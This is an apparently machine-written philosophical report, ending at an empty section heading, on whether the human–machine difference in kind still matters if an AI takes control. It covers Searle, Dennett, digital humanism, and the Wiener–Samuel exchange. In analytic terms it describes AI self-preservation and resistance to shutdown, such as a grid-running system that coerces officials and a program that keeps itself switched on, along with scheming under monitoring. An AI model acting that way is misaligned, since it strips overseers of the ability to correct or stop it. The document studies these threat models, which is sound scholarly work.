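# Whether the Difference Between Humans and Machines Still Matters if an AI Gains Control

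## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Philosophers have long disputed whether humans differ from machines in kind or only in degree. Those who defend a difference in kind, or categorical difference, include John Searle and Julian Nida-Rümelin. They hold that people are conscious, mean what they say and act for reasons of their own, and that a machine would gain none of this by performing better. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask whether an artificial system could take control of human affairs and keep it. One worry, with roots in the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, connects the two debates. If an algorithm that optimises for control attained its objectives, the categorical difference might still be real, but it would make no practical difference to anyone. In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks such success is possible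 and draws that conclusion from it, whether or not they think success is likely.

Suppose a single software system schedules the power stations of a large country, settles payments between its banks and directs its armed drones. Officials handed over these tasks one at a time because the system did each of them better and more cheaply than people had. Copies of it now run in so many data centres that nobody can switch it off, and whenever a ministry tries to return to manual operation, payments freeze and the lights go out until the ministry gives up. A philosopher then proves, to everyone's satisfaction, that the system has no inner life, so it never wanted control of the grid and feels nothing about the people who depend on it. The proof would not help officials regain control. But nobody would have reason to plead with the system, or to feel guilty about dismantling it if they could, and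 those looking for someone to blame would turn to people. Much of the dispute is about whether gains like these count as practical.

### Agency, consciousness and control

The word "agency" has two senses that should be kept separate in this dispute. One is thin agency, which means reliably bringing about an outcome across varied circumstances and obstacles, whatever goes on inside. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, define agency in nearly the same way, as observable behaviour that steers outcomes toward targets despite obstacles, and deliberately leave out consciousness, emotion and desire. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use engines as a comparison in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engine is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into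 motion, and a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside.

A thermostat has a very small amount of thin agency. When someone opens a window, it keeps the furnace on for longer and the room returns to twenty degrees. But it has only one goal and one way to reach it, so it can't warm the room if the furnace breaks. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, though it defends a stricter notion based on deliberation. A chess program has much more thin agency. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, its search finds another, so it keeps moving towards checkmate whatever the opponent does.

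Thick agency is acting on reasons one understands and intentions of one's own, as when a person throws a chess game to cheer up a child and can explain why. This is closer to what philosophers usually mean by "agency". *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports a common view that agency is the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by the agent's own beliefs and intentions. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, adds that philosophers expect an agent to have deliberated about its intentions and set its own goals, whereas an "agent" in computer science is a function from sensory inputs to actions, with goals that someone else supplies.

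A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and presumably there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Many accounts make consciousness a condition of thick agency, but not all do. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes the capacity to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions from the higher capacities to endorse those attitudes on reflection and to assess them rationally. It sets out two views of the first capacity, which differ on whether beliefs and desires require consciousness. In the opening case, the philosopher's proof that the system feels nothing would show that it lacks thick agency only if they do.

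In philosophy, intentionality means being about something. A thermostat's reading is about the room's temperature only because someone built the device and reads it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's belief that the room is cold is about the room whether or not anyone interprets the person, and philosophers call this original intentionality. Searle made this distinction in a reply to a critic in The New York Review of Books, where he grouped computers with books and temperature gauges. A chess program is harder to classify because its internal record of the position drives its moves even when nobody is watching, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for original intentionality.

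Control is the power to settle what happens even when others resist or try to take that power back. The chess program can win a game, but it has no control beyond the board because anyone can unplug it. Policy writers mostly describe control as something people lose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that diverge from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some stress the loss of direction or oversight and others the lack of any clear path to regaining control. None of these definitions requires the AI to have an inner life. But people can lose control without a machine gaining it. The International AI Safety Report, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026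 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, considers systems that operate outside anyone's control. A flood is also outside anyone's control, but it doesn't control people. The worry assumes the stronger condition, that an AI has gained power and is able to keep it.

### The argument in five steps

No single text states the worry in full, so the version below combines the work of several writers. It uses numbered premises so that readers can see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what they would have to accept as a result. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gives the same reason for using numbered premises.

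1. Harm from an AI system, and loss of control over it, depend on what the system does.
2. What the system does depends on its thin agency and its capability.
3. A system can have both of these without thick agency.
4. Suppose that such a system pursues control and succeeds.
5. Then the categorical difference between humans and machines is practically irrelevant.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports premise 1 with a thought experiment. Someone trapped on a human-sized chessboard with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, would care about which outcomes the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it met some definition of "chess player". The essay also gives a real example. In 2012, faulty trading code at Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions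 in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million, without any malice. This is good evidence that harm needs no motive, but it isn't evidence about control, since the code did nothing to stay in control of the trading.

Premise 2 is too simple. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible catastrophic AI failures, argues that superhuman cognitive performance alone does not establish a danger. Much depends on how a system's outputs reach the world and whether safeguards hold. A model that only produces text has fewer direct means of causing harm than one with access to infrastructure, and a system of modest ability can do great damage from a critical position. The premise should therefore cover the position people have given the system as well as its thin agency and capability. In the opening case, the handovers gave the system that position.

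In the same analysis, neither capability nor agency requires consciousness or human-like intention, which is premise 3 or close to it. But this follows from how the analysis defines the two terms, and a definition cannot show that anything satisfies it. Chalmers similarly stipulates that "intelligence" means behaviour and dispositions to behave, then observes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious. He is right about that, but it is still an open question whether a system without thick agency could produce such outputs across the full range of situations that taking control would involve.

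In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström comes nearer than most to stating the whole worry, and he supports it with evidence from ordinary chess programs instead of merely stipulating it. Such a program tunes its evaluation of positions by playing a great many fast games against itself. It may develop a marked tendency to double its rooks on the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. Anyone who denies that the program has desires can call this a "z-desire", with the z for zombie, but the program's moves will be the same. If a program can form that z-desire without supervision, Häggström asks, why could a far more capable one not form the z-desire to remove humanity as an obstacle? The example shows that new intermediate aims can arise in a system without anyone crediting it with an inner life. The extrapolation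 is the weak point, because chess has fixed rules and no move in the game affects whether the program is switched off. MIRI itself concedes in its essay that a machine might turn out to need human-like consciousness to match people at planning and at modelling other minds.

A different objection concerns the word "agency". *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, and that it leads people to describe systems as agents when their internal processes are nothing like those of genuine agency. The pessimist can drop the word, since none of the premises depends on it. The objection is more serious as a warning about evidence, because two systems that behave alike in every test may work quite differently inside and then behave differently in a situation that nobody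 tested.

Premise 4, the success assumption, is a supposition, so nobody has to believe it to follow the argument, but the argument relies on it to a surprising degree. Yudkowsky and Soares write, in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, that when an AI is spreading across the planet and killing us as a side effect, asking whether it is conscious "seems somewhat academic". That is no doubt true, but once a system has irrevocably won, almost nothing can help stop it, including safety research, treaties and the off switch, so the categorical difference is not a special case. The more interesting claim is that knowing about the difference would not help people even beforehand, while they can still act. Premises 1 to 3 would have to support that claim by themselves. Grey and Segerie come close to making it. They call the question of consciousness unnecessary for safety concerns, because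 an unconscious system could still scheme if it could tell when people were monitoring it and adapt its behaviour.

### Irrelevant for what?

Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on the purpose. A car's colour is irrelevant to its braking distance but relevant to finding it in a car park. When people argue about the categorical difference between humans and machines, they may have any of at least four purposes in mind, and the difference could matter for some but not others.

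Facts about what goes on inside an AI system can help predict its behaviour, because nobody knows what it would do in every possible situation and forecasters have to extrapolate from what they have seen. For example, a guard who understands why she is guarding a door will let the fire brigade through even if no drill covered it, but a guard who has only learned to keep people out may not. If somebody did know what a system would do in every situation, learning whether it was conscious would add nothing to the forecast. MIRI's essay makes a comparison with bears, whose likely behaviour we can predict without first settling whether they have experiences.

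*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) goes further and recommends building AI that is provably non-conscious, partly because a system with a justified belief that it lacks consciousness would behave differently. It would have no grounds to refuse an instruction on its own behalf, and it would not conclude that AI is a "utility monster", a being whose welfare counts for so much that morality favours it over all of humanity. Premise 2 survives even if this is right, because the prediction depends on what the system believes, and a false belief with the same content would presumably lead to the same behaviour. The proposal does add a possible use for a proof of non-consciousness, if anyone could produce one.

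That already touches on prevention, meaning what people could do to stop a system and what the downsides would be. Threats, promises and appeals to conscience sometimes work on thick agents. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, point out that blame can guide behaviour only if the party blamed is susceptible to it. Threats, promises and appeals would work on a machine without thick agency only if its design happened to make it respond to them. Otherwise, people would have to rely on limiting its access and keeping the means to shut it down. Consciousness matters here too, because shutting down a conscious system might wrong it, and people who believed this could hesitate when delay was dangerous.

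The difference between humans and machines also serves a separate purpose, which is assigning responsibility. Sileno and Zurek distinguish three roles: determining an action, justifying it, and taking the blame for it. They allow machines a low-level share in the first two and reserve blame for humans. If an owner trains a dog to attack trespassers and it kills someone after a gate is left open, the dog did the killing and the owner is liable. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues directly from the categorical difference that machines cannot be responsible for decisions because they are not aware. In the opening case, blame would then fall on the people who built the system and handed it the grid, even if no court still had the power to hold them to account.

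Whether the AI is conscious may also affect how good or bad the outcome is. MIRI's essay finds little other practical use for the question of consciousness, but it grants that we would have to give moral weight to a conscious AI's well-being. This remains true under the success assumption. Two worlds could have the same machine in control of the same people, with the machine conscious and content in only one. The machine would behave identically in both, yet many people would say that one world is better than the other.

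### Three families of reply

Replies to the worry fall into three groups according to the step they reject, and some reject the success assumption. Spiegel thinks people overestimate the danger that an armed, self-directing AI could wipe out humanity. She argues that growth in computing power, which many forecasts of superintelligence rely on, is an economic regularity, not a law of nature. This weakens forecasts based on hardware alone, but it has less force against the worry that a system could gain control because people keep handing it tasks. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk shifts between two meanings of "intelligence", general intelligence and mere skill at reaching given goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument still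 works when the term is analyzed carefully. One can also grant that success is possible and still call the assumption empty, because supposing that the machine has won already includes supposing that nothing about human beings was enough to stop it.

Those who think control requires thick agency reject Premise 3. A reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on the opinion site Mind Matters (2025) argues that desires and goals require a sense of self, and that there must be something it is like to have them. Searle argued in The New York Review of Books in 2014 that a machine could not have real malicious motivation without consciousness. Häggström's answer, which applies to both, is that a z-desire would do the same damage. To rebut it, someone who holds that control requires thick agency has to name something that taking control requires and that only thick agency can provide. Even then, anyone who thinks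 engineers may one day build a machine with thick agency has as much to fear as before.

The remaining family of responses accepts all four premises but denies that the conclusion follows. On this view, the difference between humans and machines still matters morally whoever wins, because it determines who is responsible and how valuable the outcome is. Someone who holds this view may fear AI as much as any pessimist does. The pessimist can object that judgments about blame and value are useless once nobody can act on them. But people can make those judgments now, before any machine has won, while they are still choosing what to build.

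## In what ways are humans and machines said to differ in kind?

People who think that humans and machines differ in kind disagree about what the difference is. Searle thinks it is grasping meaning. Digital humanists point to weighing reasons, some biologists to being alive, and some Aristotelian philosophers to having desires of one's own. A machine that held power would lack something different on each view, and the arguments for each view succeed or fail for different reasons.

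### Meaning

In one thought experiment, you speak only English and are locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rule book tells you which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to you, the people outside call what they pass in "a story" and "questions", and what you pass back "answers". In time you follow the rules so well that your answers read exactly like a native speaker's, but you still don't understand a word of Chinese.

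In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used this thought experiment, the Chinese room, to attack strong AI, his term for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. A computer running the program would match symbols by shape, as you did in the room. You had everything the program could give a computer and still didn't understand, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. The symbols' meaning is derived, because it comes from the people outside. Searle took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes produce original intentionality, and inferred that any other device with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

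Searle counted brains as machines, so his Chinese room argument doesn't quite divide people from machines. He held that only a machine could think, and that an engineer who duplicated the brain's causal powers would have built a machine that thinks. But he denied that running a program is enough for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. Someone who argues that people and today's computers differ in kind needs only the narrow conclusion.

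The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rule book and paper understands Chinese, and you are only one part of it, much as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answered that you could memorise the rule book and do all the work in your head. You would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the person Mr Hyde and the process the person carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll would, provided it met certain other conditions for understanding. One computer can run two programs, and nobody judges what one can do by looking at the other. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply simply assume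 that something in the room understands, which is the point in dispute. Both men seem to be right. The thought experiment shows that fluent answers don't guarantee understanding in whoever produces them, but it leaves open whether anything else in the room understands.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also lists the robot reply among the standard replies, and this one bears more directly on machines with power. It holds that if the program ran in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols, which he would match by shape as before. He later went further and argued that a computer doesn't even contain symbols. Physically, it has only currents and voltages, which people choose to read as symbols. Nida-Rümelin endorses this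 argument in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. This later argument is less convincing than the original, because not every reading fits what the machine physically does. Engineers built the processor so that a different input would have led to a different output, and that is a physical fact about it whether or not anyone reads its currents as symbols.

Suppose Searle is right on every point, and the system that runs a country's power stations and payments prints a warning that payments will stop unless the ministry restores automatic operation. The system doesn't mean this as a threat, any more than you meant the answers you pushed through the slot in the Chinese room. But if the ministry ignored the warning, payments would still stop. On Searle's later argument, the machine would no longer be computing anything if nobody were left to interpret it, but the same voltages would still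 open and close the same circuit breakers.

### Reasons

Digital humanism is a programme for using digital technology to widen human freedom without treating people as machines or machines as people. *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022) sets out its philosophical basis, starting from the idea that people author their own lives. Someone who studies in the evenings for two years while keeping her job, for example, doesn't just find the best means to a goal that something else has fixed. She also weighs reasons for and against the goal itself, and her weighing would be a sham if the result were settled before she began. An algorithm's steps are settled in advance, because the current state and the input determine what comes next. Making some steps random makes the machine harder to predict but no more responsive to reasons. So, on this view, software that appears to decide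 only simulates a decision.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think this argument still applies to machine learning, though many people suspect it doesn't, since nobody writes out the rules that a neural network follows. They argue that the training procedure is itself an algorithm, and that someone has to specify beforehand which results count as good. People set the task of recognising faces, for example, even when a network develops its own method for doing it.

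The argument is harder to defend on free will. Compatibilists, who Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say dominate the current debate, think a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Suppose the state of the world last week made it certain that a juror would vote to acquit. Her weighing of the evidence still led to that vote, and different evidence would have led to a different one, so her deliberation was real. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object that compatibilists ask only whether we are free to do what we wish, not whether we are free to choose our wishes. They think this kind of freedom falls short of how we see ourselves, and that without real freedom we could no longer praise, blame or hold anyone responsible. They may be right, but that isn't evidence that we have such freedom.

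Nida-Rümelin also argues from mathematical logic. A formal system derives statements from axioms by fixed rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system F is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer program could list, then there is a true statement G about numbers that F can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. In his argument, if F captured all of a mathematician's reasoning, she couldn't prove G. But she can see that G is true, so F doesn't capture her reasoning, and the same argument applies to any other proposed system. *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* cites Lucas and treats the theorem as showing that a machine model can't adequately capture human insight.

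Hilary Putnam had already identified the gap in this reasoning in 1960. The mathematician can show only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. If F is the whole of her reasoning, she would have to know that she never contradicts herself, which few mathematicians would claim. Nida-Rümelin also says that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", doesn't allow algorithmic proof writing. This overstates the result. A program that works through possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of every valid formula. But no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid, and nobody has shown that people can do this either.

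The book also cites failures of the software of its day, such as failing to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Programs can now solve many of these puzzles, but such failures were never good evidence for a difference in kind, since better programs were always going to overcome them. Near the end, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede that software-controlled systems might one day have mental states, even insight, if such states can emerge from simpler processes that don't determine them. They see no principled reason why only biological matter could have them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Gödel, which would rule out insight in any algorithm, unless a system with emergent insight would no longer count as just running an algorithm.

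Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy provides a similar distinction without relying on logic or on claims about determinism. For Kant, people are autonomous when they act on principles they give themselves through reason, and heteronomous when they act on ends that come from elsewhere. Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, classes algorithms as what Kant called imperatives of skill, which are instructions for reaching an end, whether or not the end is good. In Kant's example, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as instructions, because each serves its purpose perfectly. On this view, a self-driving car is automatic, though people often call it autonomous. Nida-Rümelin distances himself from Kant's ethics, but Nagl thinks digital humanism needs more of it. A compatibilist might object that humans also get their capacity to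 question ends from genes and upbringing. A Kantian can grant this, because what matters is whether someone can assess an end and reject it for a reason, not how they acquired the ability. But then the argument doesn't show that a machine could never acquire it.

None of this is comforting if the machine already holds power. A system with perfect skill and no ability to ask whether its goal is good is roughly what pessimists fear. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship, and warn that giving software power over life and death would unleash hell on earth. They also describe a real case in which an insurance employee misunderstood a customer and entered the wrong policy. The company's software put the contract into effect, took money from his account and kept writing to him for weeks. When he withdrew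 the payment authorisation, it sent notices and then threats of legal action, until a phone call reached a person who intervened. Everyone involved agreed that it was a mistake. The software had no reasons of its own for demanding the money, but that didn't help the customer, who still had to find somebody who could overrule it.

### Life

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, a self-published essay, argues that only systems that produce and maintain themselves are agents. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such systems autopoietic. A bacterium, for example, takes in food, rebuilds its membrane and replaces its parts, and it dies if it stops. Because an organism can die, some things are good or bad for it, and it has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is staying alive. Its other goals matter to it because of that one. A chess program has nothing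 comparable at stake, since its hardware lasts just as long whether it wins or loses. Its goal of winning came from its programmers.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger similarly argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. He cites *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who traced an organism's concern for its own existence to metabolism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related case about consciousness in 2025. He defends biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for his own view, and suspects that consciousness depends on being a living thing that must regulate its body to survive. He also warns against assuming that systems will become conscious as they become more intelligent. If he is right, a machine could outperform people at almost everything without being conscious.

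One difficulty for the biological view is that engineers may learn to build things that maintain themselves. Bruiger quotes two researchers on biobots, which are robots made of living cells, who see no principled reason why future versions couldn't have the same agency as evolved creatures. A defender of the view can accept this and count the biobots as agents, but it is harder to explain why agency requires a stake in one's own survival. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is surely acting for a reason other than his own survival. Perhaps agency first arose in creatures that had to keep themselves alive but no longer depends on that, just as writing began with accounts and is now used for poetry.

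Bruiger argues that when the world doesn't match a goal, a system can change either the world or the goal, and that neither is better for a system with no stake in its own survival. A hungry animal can't solve its problem by deciding that it would rather not eat, but a chess program that keeps losing could, as far as its own interests go, just as well adopt losing as its aim. This is a good argument that the aim of winning isn't the program's own. It is less useful for predicting how the program will behave, because its programmers have already made it respond to losing by looking for a better move.

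On the biological view, the system that runs the grid isn't an agent, since people make its drives and replace them when they fail. That dependence might give people some leverage, but because they supply the spare parts, not because the system lacks agency. If the system took over the factories and repaired itself, it would need people less and come closer to being autopoietic, which would strengthen its claim to be an agent. Bruiger accepts that even a machine with no such claim could do terrible damage. He writes that someone could order Deep Blue to improve its chess by taking over the internet, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He would blame the insane human being who gave the order.

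### Desires of one's own

Suppose a colleague is about to take the blame for your mistake. You might decide whether to own up by working out which choice would leave you better off. Or you might ask whether staying silent would make you a coward. The philosopher Charles Taylor called the second kind of thinking strong evaluation, because it judges the worth of one's motives and not only the results of acting on them. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses Taylor as her example of what she calls the volitional view of agency, which she traces to Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous by repeatedly choosing to act as the kind of person they hope to be.

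Taylor added that things must matter to an agent. We say that a computer is calculating the payroll only because we are using it for that. If somebody ran the same program tomorrow to work out the digits of pi, the computer would be doing that instead. Its purposes depend on its users, whereas people and animals have original purposes. (On Taylor's view, animals have only part of what human agents have, because they don't evaluate strongly.) A machine has neither an original purpose nor any wish to become a certain kind of being, so on the volitional view it isn't an agent.

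Dai considers an objection based on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles and learns from the judgments. This looks a little like strong evaluation, since it in effect selects the version of the model that is better according to the principles. Dai replies that humans wrote the list, so the purpose is still derived. But most of us also got our first principles from other people, such as parents and teachers. If an outside origin disqualifies the model, it is hard to see why it doesn't also disqualify a person whose parents raised her to be honest.

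A defender of Taylor can say that this person made honesty her own by choosing it again and again when lying would have been easier. Dai contrasts this with a trained model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) don't change when it answers a question, so its choices don't shape what it becomes. She allows that a model that kept learning would differ in this respect, but says its weights would still represent only the world and contain no sense of self. It isn't clear how she could know this, since she also thinks nobody can test whether a system is evaluating strongly. The volitional view explains well what we admire in people, but it is a much weaker method for finding out which systems have that quality.

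If the view is correct, a machine in power would not be vain, vindictive or ambitious, but it also could not be ashamed. Human rulers occasionally see what they have become and give up some of their power because of it. A machine that never asked what it was becoming would not have that reason to step aside. Dai doesn't suggest that it would be any less effective. She says that purpose is orthogonal to capability, meaning that a gain in one implies nothing about the other. She accuses writers on existential risk of inferring volition from capability. That may be fair to some of them, but it doesn't apply to the five-step argument, in which the system is assumed to have no will.

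### The case against a difference in kind

Daniel Dennett thought that all such accounts look for something extra that people don't have either. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what it would be rational for it to do if it had certain beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance, and it is the only practical way for a player to predict a good chess computer. You can't trace the currents and you probably don't know the program, but you can expect the computer to see that its queen is under attack and move the queen. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it truly has them.

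Dennett also argued against original intentionality. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until then. It will have to find energy, avoid unforeseen dangers and deal with other robots that need the same resources. You can't give it instructions for every case, so you design it to form its own plans. On Searle's view, everything it "wants" is derived from your wish to survive. But Dennett says natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. So if the robot's intentionality is merely derived, ours is too, and it is hard to count ours as real without saying the same of the robot's.

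Searle would say that this confuses what caused us to have minds with what gives our thoughts meaning. Evolution doesn't interpret us, and our thoughts stand for things only to us. This is a fair point about evolution, but the robot's designer, who is asleep in the capsule, isn't interpreting the robot either.

Functionalism, a wider family of views, holds that what makes something a mental state is what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and efforts to make it stop. A silicon device with a state that played the same role would be in pain. Dai reports that Christian List and Philip Pettit define agency in a similar way. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Their example is a simple robot. Dai applies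 the definition to a robot arm tasked with moving a bowl to the sink, and the arm seems to meet it.

Nida-Rümelin thinks it absurd to equate pain with behaviour, and mentions the super-Spartan, an imaginary person who is in agony but never flinches. This counts against behaviourists, who identify pain with pain behaviour, but a functionalist can say that the Spartan has an inner state that would make him flinch if his training didn't suppress it. Dennett is more vulnerable to an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. Anyone taking the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but it only looks them up. The table of replies would be far too large to build, but the example still suggests that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it thinks, which functionalists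 can accept. Consciousness remains the hardest thing for them to explain, because it seems possible to describe everything that pain does and still leave out how it feels.

Functionalists who fear AI don't need to claim that a difference in kind between humans and machines would be irrelevant, because they don't think there is one. On Dennett's view, a system that reliably pursued control would want it in much the same sense as a politician does. If he is right, that casts doubt on the premise that such a system could lack thick agency, but it wouldn't help the people under the system's control.

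### Limits that some of the authors add

None of the four accounts, as stated, includes a premise about what a machine can bring about. Searle's argument requires a machine that performs well, because there would be nothing to explain if the room's answers were obviously wrong. Searle wrote that the same argument would apply to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His 2014 claim that real malice requires consciousness is an addition to this argument, and it concerns the machine's motives rather than its abilities.

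Digital humanists do claim that software has limits, but that claim needs a separate argument. Searle used "weak AI" to mean the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, which he didn't object to. Nida-Rümelin uses the term for the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thought, and he rejects it. He relies on the argument from Gödel and on the claim that a fully predictable mind could never produce a genuinely new idea. Someone could reject both and still agree with him that a simulated decision isn't a decision. Even if the argument from Gödel is sound, machines could still do a great deal, because tasks such as running a power grid don't require settling every question in arithmetic.

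Nagl argues that the expectation that computers will acquire superintelligence isn't well founded, because algorithms serve ends that others have set. But a person can be extremely good at serving someone else's ends, as Kant's poisoner could be if he were working for hire.

Bruiger also claims that a machine that isn't alive has no concept of its own existence and so won't act to preserve itself unless someone tells it to. This claim matters most for control because, if it were true, people could keep many machines safe by never giving that instruction. But it doesn't follow from his definition of an agent, which concerns whose goals a system pursues. A program searching for ways to finish a task might find that staying switched on is one of them, whoever set the task.

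## Does a machine need a will of its own to take control?

Bruiger's claim that a lifeless machine won't protect itself unless someone tells it to is one version of an older inference that a machine is no threat because it has no will. Two exchanges tested this inference, one in the journal *Science* in 1960 and the other after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of very capable AI, in 2014. The inference depends on the premise that only something with a will can be a threat. A landslide is a threat without a will, so the premise doesn't hold for threats in general. It is more plausible for taking control, which requires persisting when other people resist, because most of what we know about that kind of persistence comes from creatures that want something.

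### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

The idea that machines might become conscious and turn on their makers dates back to Samuel Butler in 1872, according to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) revived Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind, but left out consciousness. He thought people dismissed the prediction because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and therefore that people can always step in and change what it does. He wrote that machines in Butler's day supplied only power, but that by 1960 they also did some thinking and communicating.

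His main evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the highest-scoring move. Suppose a capture wins one piece but leaves the program with two fewer available moves next turn. If a piece counts for 3 points and an available move for 1, the capture scores 3 − 2 = 1, which beats a quiet move that changes nothing and scores 0. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and calculates which weights best fit the wins and losses. If it now counts each available move as 2 points, the same capture scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the program prefers the quiet move, and an opponent who used the capture as bait needs a different trap. The programmer chose what the program would count, but the new weights came from the program's review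 of its games.

Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, checkers programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that the programs had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. That conclusion is a bit strong, because a programmer who could no longer win at checkers could still turn the program off.

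Wiener's argument about timing is better, because it applies even when people are able to switch the machine off. People with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their bodies. Controlling a machine also takes information as well as strength, and if the machine works faster than we can follow, we may not know until too late that we should turn it off. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also expected learning machines to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could practise only on war games, because enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country actually wanted, the machine might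 win by those rules and destroy the nation. He warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

The factory and the war machine can both do damage without a will. But the factory doesn't oppose its owner and would stop if he told it to, so it shows people losing control without a machine gaining any. Only one of Wiener's comparisons is really about power. He wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master, because complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. But the slave was dangerous because he had wishes of his own. Without them, it isn't obvious why more intelligence should make anyone less obedient. A critic could fairly object that the comparison assumes the machine has a will.

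The critic was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program. His reply appeared in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone hasn't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

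Samuel's claim that nothing comes out unless someone has put it in could mean that everything a program does follows from its code and its inputs. That is true, but it is also true of a program that prints the millionth prime number, and the program's author probably doesn't know that number. The claim could also mean that someone wanted or foresaw what comes out. That would be reassuring, but it was false of Samuel's own program, which beat him using weights he hadn't chosen. There was nothing magical about this, and it has no bearing on whether people have free will.

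The phrase "subsidiary intentions" also covers more than Samuel seems to have noticed. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards his son is killed by factory machinery at work, and the son's employer sends the father £200. If a machine following rules that someone had specified had found this way to get the money, the son's death would count as a subsidiary intention derived from the father's wish, even though the father would have given far more than £200 to prevent it. So tracing a machine's aim back to a person doesn't show that the person would approve of it or could stop it in time.

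### When nobody specified the behaviour

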